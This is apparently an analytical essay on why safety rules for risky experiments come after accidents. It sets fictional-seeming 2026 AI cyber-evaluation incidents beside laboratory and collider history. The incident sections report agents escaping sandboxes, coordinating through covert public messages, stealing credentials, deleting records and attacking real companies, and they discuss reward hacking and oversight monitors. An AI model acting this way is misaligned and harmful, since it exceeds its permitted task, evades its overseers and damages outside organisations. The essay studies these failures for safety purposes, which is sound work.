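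Some critics remained unconvinced. The physicist Rainer Plaga proposed another way black holes might be dangerous, and Giddings and Mangano responded shortly before the LHC started. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* notes that they answered only some of Plaga's points. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* maintains that they showed the proposal to be inconsistent and that their original paper already covered such cases. CERN also lists endorsements from physics societies and Nobel laureates. The endorsements show how widely physicists agreed, but they are not independent proofs, since most endorsers probably relied on the same few papers.

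Both colliders have since run for years without causing a catastrophe. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weak evidence that they were safe, because nobody would be alive to report a catastrophe. Data from the LHC's first collisions between heavy nuclei are more informative. They confirmed the main assumptions behind the argument that strangelets would not form, and CERN added a note to its safety report in 2011.

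## AI tests that reached real people and systems in 2026

Before physicists switched on a collider, they examined how it might destroy the Earth. AI companies had also promised to look for severe dangers, but mostly before releasing a model rather than before testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

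### What review existed before July 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels, and Anthropic promised stricter precautions at each higher level. Other developers adopted similar policies, and by February 2025 METR, an independent group that tests AI models, listed policies from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

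These policies mainly governed release and security. A company would test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crossed a threshold, the company would have to protect it better against theft and add safeguards before the public could use it. Unlike biosafety levels, which set rules for carrying out an experiment, AI safety levels mostly determined what a company did once it had the results.

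This left a gap in the precautions for the test itself. Nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until someone has tested it, so the result comes too late to set them. Marburg virus had posed the same problem in 1967. Anthropic's policy also had no threshold for cyberattacks as late as August 2026.

OpenAI had two review bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses what the company's most advanced models can do, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and advises its leaders. A board committee oversees safety and security more broadly. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says these bodies reviewed the repairs afterwards, but does not mention either of them approving the test beforehand.

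Evaluators took some precautions. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each test, and its staff tightly controlled network access in every kind of evaluation except cyber tests. Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI developers, normally checked that the fictional companies in its scenarios did not share names with real ones. But none of these organisations has described a review body that had to approve a dangerous test before it ran, as an institutional biosafety committee must for some work with microbes.

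METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release, so testing them just before release is not enough. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) rated known incidents by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its task and what it had done to avoid detection. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. AISI has also found cheating in its own cyber tests. The Decoder reports that all five models in one study tried to get around the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

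The models were also becoming much more capable. In May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for tests (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In 3 of 10 attempts, it solved the range that no earlier model had completed. A judgement about internet access that was reasonable for 2025 models was no longer safe to rely on.

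### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, both without the filters it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach a shared service for installing software.

OpenAI judged the risk itself. Its staff had tested the sandbox and balanced security against usefulness, based on their understanding of the threat at the time. They assumed that the shared service offered no way out and that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately, but both assumptions were wrong.

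The company missed several chances to discover this before the agents reached Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and data, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The sequence below comes from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
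|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another | A team saw some of this, but testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about activity in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brought down the shared service | Security staff found that agents had taken control of it, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it |
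| 7 July | | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Testing continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alarm went off | Staff stopped ExploitGym, connected it to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day |

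By early July, people inside the company had seen enough to justify a longer stop. One team had watched an agent reach the internet in May. Staff investigating the June alarm had traced it to ExploitGym and to agents exchanging messages through the shared service. But the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the messages or did not see what they meant. They closed the routes that agents had already used, and agents found another within about a day of the restart. The J-PARC researcher similarly restarted the beam 13 minutes after an alarm, before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

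OpenAI already had a system that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for tests of its more capable models.

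A review beforehand might also have raised doubts about the tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Asking "what if the agent cannot do this?", as chemists would in a what-if analysis, could have led someone to remove those tasks or give agents a way to stop.

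The agents took passwords and keys from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a public page and misused other services' customer accounts. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Nobody was physically hurt, but the loss of control damaged another company, so this was an accident rather than a near miss.

The public account of the warnings may still be incomplete. In a September letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *Time* report in which an employee of the company said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. Reporting laws may not help much. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed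 out that the European rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced all three to tests that Irregular had built.

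Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the faulty setup. Checking every connection before the tests began would probably have exposed it. Similarly, the inspector who assessed the smallpox laboratory at Birmingham in 1976 relied on an assumption about how staff worked and did not watch them work.

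One of the tests also involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website. Irregular had checked the name beforehand but missed the website, which was not widely known. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each assessment involves thousands of simulations. Agents overstepped in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because the agents were supposed to attack something, ordinary security alarms could not distinguish the few dangerous runs from the rest.

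The harm differed between the three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the systems of the company with the matching name and reached several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted some records.
- Harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
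- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The April incident had therefore gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic found it only because another company had an accident.

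Irregular's tests had also caused problems for other developers. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, and disclosed this on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed the next day that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered and altered another company's systems after a mistake in setting up a test, according to the personal blog onyxdigital.

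In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic staff found a batch of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems after failing to abandon its task. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no other case as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have gone unnoticed for longer if nobody outside had asked for the records.

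### The AI Security Institute

AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public announcement. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an old one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had judged the risk itself, when models were weaker. Its staff gave agents open internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect the agents to use it against real people. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to revisit this judgement, even though its own tests in May had shown how quickly models were improving.

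The instructions were also incomplete. They listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover what the agents could do on the internet. AISI had been unsure whether models trained to behave well needed such guidance. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began checking within minutes, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nobody had been watching the test live, so the agents had been active for up to three days by then. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the incident on 3 August.

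AISI has found no resulting harm, partly because people outside the institute were careful. One refused a change that an agent tried to make to public software, and another, suspicious of the agent's code, opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI thinks that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. AISI had the mildest outcome of the three organisations despite having the loosest containment, so the outcome does not show that its precautions were better.

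### What outsiders could check

METR also searched its own tests. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's first search had missed a case. METR had separately discovered that outsiders had used a stolen key to its account for about three weeks that spring, consuming roughly $600,000 in computing credits. Its staff had not noticed, partly because they were used to running tests that consume huge amounts of credits.

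OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, under considerable restrictions:

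- OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the response after the alarm of 19 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.
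- There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. This model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI also helped by sharing unredacted transcripts, making nine researchers available and twice inviting the investigators back when the first data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the assessment and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

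The restrictions still matter for hazard review because the investigators could establish what the agents did, but not why work continued after the sighting in May, why staff let the run continue in June or who approved the restart in July. On those points the public has little beyond OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this account also leaves out the exact instructions staff gave the agents.

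Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate what had happened, and called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony. The Chemical Safety Board did this kind of work after the explosion at Texas Tech. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation, IAPP reported.

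Anthropic offered METR better terms, at least on paper. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident. METR would then have a large part in all three investigations, though it depends on AI companies for access to the models it tests. Relying on it so heavily is a weakness, even if it may well be the best qualified group for the work.

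### Rogue agents or badly designed tests?

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Out-Law reported that commentators had asked whether the developers were showing off how powerful their products were. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. That may be fair criticism of how OpenAI presented the news, but it does not make a staged incident likely, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

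A more serious objection is that the agents did roughly what anyone should have expected. The programmer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' internet access, and found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off too. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had received false information about where they were.

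There is good evidence that the design of the tests mattered. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, as intended. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside an ExploitGym task. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

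But the design does not fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested its first explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the model's statements about its beliefs, and now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task. The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

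It is even harder to excuse OpenAI's agents as confused. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. Some refused, so the situation did not force agents to take part. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they had no reason to touch.

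AISI's evidence is more mixed. Agents overstepped in some runs even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, but AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the Hugging Face attack. One implication is that better sandboxes will not fix the models' behavior. Anthropic built a simulated cyber task that an agent could solve only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These figures may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. In the real incident, however, Mythos 5 had mistakenly called its surroundings a simulation.

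The harm at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests required both poor containment and bad behavior by the models. Willison's criticism applies mainly to the evaluators, who should have prepared for agents to attack real targets if such attacks were unsurprising.

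## Why rules tend to come after accidents

Eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR warned that AI models could be dangerous before their release. Most of the older hazards show a similar gap between a warning and a rule. The table gives the five dates for each hazard, as far as the record allows.

| Hazard | Specialists knew of it | First clear warning | Triggering event | Rule | Review body |
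|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in American laboratories | 1893 | 1941 | No single event | 1984 (guidance) | None for most unmodified microbes; NIH proposed one in 2026 |
| Smallpox in British laboratories | Long known | 1966, Birmingham outbreak | March 1973, London outbreak | June 1973 | November 1975 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 (suspected) | 1971 | 1973, an easier splicing method | June 1976 | October 1974 |
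| Viruses made more transmissible | By 2004 | 2004 | 2011, ferret experiments | March 2012 | 2017 |
| Mirror bacteria | By 2024 | December 2024 | None | July 2026 (US funding ban) | National board due October 2026 |
| Explosives at Texas Tech | Long known | About 2007, two near misses | January 2010, explosion | 2010 | After the explosion |
| Plutonium assembled by hand | By early 1945 | Early 1945, two unplanned bursts | Fatal accidents in August 1945 and May 1946 | 1946 | Management review from 1947 |
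| Collider catastrophe | 1983 (studied) | 1999, letters to a magazine | July 1999, press alarm | None | Temporary panels only |
| Cyber tests of AI agents | By 2025 | January 2025 | July 2026, attacks on outsiders | October 2026, at AISI | None known before the attacks |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. For example, a German manual advised against mouth pipetting in 1919, and treating that as the first warning about laboratory infections would add 22 years to the wait. The rows are also not a random sample, so the share of late rules among them does not show how often rules come late in general. *Barry Turner*, an article on another pioneer of the subject, quotes a similar complaint from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who said that accident investigators examine the systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not.

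The table is more useful for seeing when the delays occurred. British officials had a smallpox code within three months of the London outbreak. The US government and Texas Tech also produced rules within months of their triggering events. The long waits came earlier, when people had a warning but no triggering event: seven years for transmissible viruses, about three at Texas Tech, and 43 for laboratory infections, which never had a single trigger. So the difficulty of drafting a rule explains little of the delay. A good explanation has to account both for the people who had a warning and did nothing and for the geneticists, who acted on theirs.

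### Why a death gets more attention than a statistic

Political scientists usually begin their explanations with attention. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when people notice a problem, a proposal for dealing with it is available, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called this brief opportunity a "window". A disaster can make people notice the problem, and Kingdon called such a disaster a "focusing event".

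Birkland (2018) thinks Kingdon's original description of focusing events was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's narrower definition, in which a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time.

The London smallpox outbreak matches this definition closely, unlike laboratory infections in general. Pike's count of those infections grew a few cases at a time over decades, and Kingdon thought that officials often don't pay attention to statistics like these until an event prompts them to.

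Kingdon's theory also helps explain why the White House responded to mishandled anthrax, forgotten smallpox and a mislabelled flu virus in 2014 by pausing a different kind of research, gain-of-function experiments. Critics of those experiments already had their proposals, and the three incidents gave them a policy window even though the proposals did not match the problem very well.

Recombinant DNA does not easily fit this pattern. The scientists themselves raised the alarm, before anyone was hurt and before most of the public had heard of the technique. If the discovery of an easier splicing method counted as a focusing event, almost any news would count too.

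Many disasters change very little. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change, and that experience has to accumulate first. At Los Alamos, Daghlian's death led to a ban on working alone, but the laboratory stopped assembly by hand only after Slotin's death. The 2016 explosion at the University of Hawaii had no comparable effect on national rules.

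The theory of focusing events would be circular if an event counted as "focusing" only once a rule had followed. Birkland therefore refers to *potential* focusing events, which researchers can identify from their suddenness, harm and scope. However, nobody can tell beforehand which of these events will lead to a rule.

### Warnings that nobody put together

In 1976 the British sociologist Barry Turner studied organisations that had accidents by comparing the public inquiries into three disasters. He extended the work two years later in *Man-Made Disasters*. Each disaster followed what Turner called an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradicted the official view of the hazard accumulated unnoticed. People dismissed complaints from outsiders, or were reluctant to fear the worst. Sometimes a visible problem drew attention away from a larger one.

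OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack resembles one of Turner's cases. Different staff saw the warnings in May and June, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not connect them. The July outage may have acted as a decoy, drawing attention away from the larger problem of cooperation between agents. Staff repaired the broken service, but the cooperation continued.

Slotin's accident does not fit the explanation that warnings are scattered across an organisation, because the people in the room could watch the screwdriver. Schreiber thought most of them knew enough to object and had deferred to Slotin's judgement. Turner also wrote that powerful groups can decide which hazards an organisation recognises. That describes some of the professors at Texas Tech rather well, but it is a different explanation and needs a different remedy, since better communication would not have helped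 people who already knew about the danger.

Diane Vaughan, another American sociologist, built on Turner's work in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. She called what happened at NASA the "normalization of deviance". People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes normal. At Birmingham, staff handled more and more smallpox virus on the open bench, and the reviewers took reassurance from the start in the years that laboratories had worked safely in worse conditions.

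AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in tests of advanced models, so its staff were not departing from a standard. They kept the same practice while the models became more dangerous, and a safety inspector comparing the test with the previous year's would have found nothing to report.

Vaughan's idea of normalisation doesn't explain Karen Wetterhahn's case, because she used the gloves and ventilated hood that her colleagues considered appropriate. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after several years without an accident, which can also look like normalisation. But NIH did so openly and in stages, while scientists were testing whether the bacteria could survive or deliver a virus, whereas nobody at Birmingham had checked why nothing was going wrong.

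### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

Perrow doubted that better organisation could prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody can predict if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in unfamiliar ways, and in a tightly coupled system one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

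The model case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Downer (2010) retells in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. It involved several faults, none of them remarkable by itself. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves and cut off cooling water. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag covered the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve malfunctioned, and its indicator light was wrong.

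Among the laboratory accidents, the one at J-PARC comes closest to fitting. A power supply failed, the whole beam arrived before any shutdown could act, the melted target leaked from a container that was not airtight, and fans blew the radioactive material outdoors. Yet someone could have foreseen most of this by asking what would happen if all the protons arrived at once. The Texas Tech accident does not fit at all, because two students made a hundred times the permitted amount of an explosive.

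Perrow never claimed that most accidents were of this kind, and attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisations and their surroundings. Turner's later co-author Nick Pidgeon and others have found complexity and coupling hard to apply in practice. The larger difficulty is that Perrow explains why accidents happen despite rules, rather than why rules follow accidents. Specialists had foreseen nearly every hazard in the table, so unforeseeability rarely explains why no rule came first.

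Downer describes another kind of unforeseeable accident, in which engineers hold a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. In 1988 a large piece of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the metal skin so that a tear would stop at reinforcing strips and open a small flap. It had also pressurised and depressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty bonding and flew in salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets joined up and ran past the strips.

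According to Downer, the cracks were not a "missed warning" in any useful sense before the accident, because experts could look at them without knowing what they meant. After the accident, engineers knew what to look for and changed how they inspected old aircraft. Anthropic's search for further incidents gives an idea of how much irrelevant material can surround the relevant cases. Its automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Anthropic ended up with seven runs that mattered.

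The best reason for writing some rules late is that a precise rule needs a number or a named practice, and often only a failure reveals which one. CERN could size its relief valves properly once it had seen how fast helium actually escaped. Marburg virus could not appear on a list of dangerous microbes until it had infected somebody.

Precise rules can still come before an accident. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA set a numerical limit on the survival of test genes before anyone had seen a harmful escape. The limit was largely a guess, and NIH relaxed most of the guidelines' requirements within a few years. The early rules were probably too strict, but waiting for enough evidence to write better ones might have meant waiting until someone was hurt.

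It is also convenient to say "nobody could have known" after an accident because, as DeLeo and colleagues note, this moves the blame from people to chance. A laboratory could have tested Wetterhahn's gloves in an afternoon, so their failure was not one of Downer's cases, although it resembles them.

### Who gets hurt and who decides

Economists have a simpler explanation, which is that an experimenter gets the benefits of a quick result, such as a publication or a product ready for release, but may bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The rest is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people who had no say. Experimenters will then take less care than they would if they bore all the harm, and will have little reason to ask for a rule.

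The people burdened by a precaution may not be the ones harmed without it. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a longer pause in July would have burdened OpenAI, but resuming testing harmed another company's systems. Similarly, the person in charge of a laboratory is often not the one doing the experiment, as when Sheri Sangji was burned in the laboratory Patrick Harran ran.

A chemical company owns the plant that an explosion would destroy, so ICI had strong reasons to look for hazards early, and it developed HAZOP without a law requiring it. The same incentive did not prevent the accident at Flixborough, where Nypro owned the plant but sketched the fatal pipe in chalk.

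Slotin again doesn't fit, since he was the person closest to the plutonium and took the risk anyway. Berg doesn't fit either, because he stopped after a colleague's telephone call even though the possible harm from tumour genes in gut bacteria would have fallen mostly on strangers. Self-interest is therefore an incomplete explanation, though I expect it to matter more for companies racing each other than for a professor whose experiment could wait.

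### What a clean record can show

People often wait for an accident before making rules because they take the absence of accidents as evidence of safety. Statisticians can measure how strong that evidence is, and it is weaker than most people expect.

Suppose every run of an experiment has the same chance *p* of an incident, and no run affects another. The chance of completing *n* runs without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

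(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommend using it when there are more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 5%.

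An evaluator who relies on incident-free runs needs about 30,000 of them to show that incidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Even a system that meets this standard will often fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without an incident.

AI evaluators can run that many tests, but microbiologists cannot. A hundred laboratories would need three centuries to accumulate 30,000 laboratory-years, so nobody can establish a very low rate of escapes from the record alone. Microbiologists have to rely on arguments about the barriers, which have all the weaknesses of Fouchier's calculation.

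O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, also specifies that the formula applies to independent events with a constant probability. Boeing's 150,000 pressure cycles didn't meet those conditions, because Boeing was testing one piece of fuselage and each cycle wore the metal a little more. The formula therefore can't be used to put the chance of a major crack below 1 in 50,000 per cycle.

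### 1 in 23,500, or 1 in 12?

The AI incidents of 2026 show that a past rate can be badly misleading when conditions change. In July Anthropic reported 6 affected runs among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's test began the day after Anthropic found those runs, and agents overstepped in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. At Anthropic's rate, AISI would expect to repeat its whole test more than 190 times before seeing one affected run.

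These two figures do not measure the same thing:

- Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's real systems. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including attempts that failed.
- Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude *could* have reached the internet. In many of them it may never have had a working connection. AISI had given all its agents one on purpose.
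- The models differed. AISI used Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs, and 9 of those were affected, or about 1 in 5. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1 run out of 35.

The other five models had no incidents in AISI's remaining 44 runs. Even if the five could be treated as a single model, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its incident rate at about 7%.

Anthropic's figure has also changed. The fourth incident brought the number of affected runs to seven, but that incident came from transcripts the first search had missed, so it would be wrong to divide seven by 141,006. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the later search would give 1 in 69 million, which means very little because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

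The runs were also not independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages that offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Records from different companies can be linked too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in Irregular's wrongly connected test environments. Adding up clean runs from several developers would therefore give false reassurance if those developers all bought their tests from one company.

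Incident records will remain difficult to compare while people count different events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes one public database that includes events in which AI very nearly caused harm, and another that also includes events that only had the potential to cause harm. Recent laws tend to use narrower categories. The same evaluator could therefore have no incidents under one definition and many under another.

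### What the early cases had in common

If past accident rates are a poor guide to a new kind of experiment, review has to start before much of a record exists. The clearest cases of such early review are recombinant DNA, particle colliders and mirror bacteria. A wartime example is the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Four conditions recur in these cases, though not every case meets all four.

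The feared harm was hard or impossible to undo. Nobody can remove a bacterium that has spread through the human population, let alone restore a planet. Even people who thought the danger remote could see that waiting to find out was a bad plan.

In all three cases, people whom the experimenters could not easily ignore raised the alarm. Scientists who had been working towards the experiment themselves did so for recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria. At Brookhaven, readers of a magazine did, followed by the world's press. Colleagues cannot dismiss a respected critic's concern as ignorance, as they can an outsider's, but the Brookhaven case suggests that embarrassment can also make experimenters respond.

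A single organisation could delay the work, because NIH paid for much of the relevant biology in the United States and each collider had one owner. Research on mirror bacteria is harder to control because chemists in several countries could contribute to it.

Scientists had little to lose when they paused recombinant DNA research, because it had no practical use yet. Similarly, nobody is close enough to making a mirror bacterium to lose much by stopping. Delaying the LHC would have been more disruptive, because the machine was almost ready to start when the 2008 review came out. That review was early too, but it probably had less power to change the outcome.

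These conditions are not enough. Before the ferret experiments, the Fink committee had given a respected warning in 2004 about a harm that could be irreversible, and NIH was funding both teams, yet no one had to review the proposals in advance. The missing condition may have been agreement that delay would do little harm, since flu researchers thought their results were needed to prepare for a pandemic. It may also have mattered that the committee was warning about other people's future experiments, whereas Pollack had telephoned the person about to do one.

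Some early rules came from routine agency work, without any alarm to prompt them. OSHA wrote the laboratory standard because its factory rules suited laboratories badly, and DOE wrote the accelerator order partly so that its nuclear rules would not apply to accelerators. Both agencies already had the job of writing safety rules, and routine work of this kind is easier to arrange than a conference like Asilomar.

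The AI tests of July 2026 met few of the conditions. Most of the foreseeable harm looked repairable, several companies and governments were testing models separately, and developers wanted results from Irregular within two or three days. But at least one evaluator, AISI, was able to accept a delay. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and was ready to resume most of its work about two months later.

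### The case for trial and error

It may be sensible for most rules to come late. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended a version of this view for years. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two ways to manage risk. People can proceed by trial and error, fixing problems as they appear, or they can demand "trial without error" and allow nothing until somebody has shown it to be safe. The second approach relies on anticipation, which Wildavsky called "a mode of control by a central mind", as quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*. But nobody can predict most dangers, so relying on anticipation means spending a great deal on hazards that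 never materialise. It also means blocking new things that would have made people safer, such as a drug still waiting for approval. Wildavsky thought a society usually does better to build up resilience, the ability to recover from errors and learn from them.

The history of laboratory rules offers some evidence that precautions taken before an accident can target the wrong thing and hold back research. Scientists worked for years under precautions against recombinant DNA that turned out to be excessive. The 2025 suspension of virus research also halted studies of tuberculosis, and people who might have benefited from research held back in these ways have no way of knowing what they missed.

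Wildavsky accepted limits on trial and error. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This covers vacuum bubbles and probably mirror bacteria, but the principle is harder to apply when researchers disagree about the risk. Lipsitch thinks an altered flu virus could start a pandemic, and Fouchier thinks the chance is negligible, so they would disagree about whether trial and error is allowed.

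Critics have challenged Wildavsky's argument on different grounds. A review sympathetic to markets, published by the Cato Institute, criticized him for paying too little attention to better diagnostics and medicines, which weakened his own case against exhaustive testing. *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety* (Rothenberg, 1993) examined Wildavsky's claim that repairing damage through markets is better than preventing it through regulation. He based this claim on uncertainty, society's complexity and competing firms' ability to learn by trial and error.

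A more practical objection is that trial and error works only if somebody notices the error. American laboratories worked with dangerous microbes for decades, yet most of those in one survey kept no record of accidents. Anthropic took months to discover some of its models' break-ins. Staff at Los Alamos could learn from unintended bursts in their remotely operated experiments, because the bursts were impossible to overlook and did not kill anyone.

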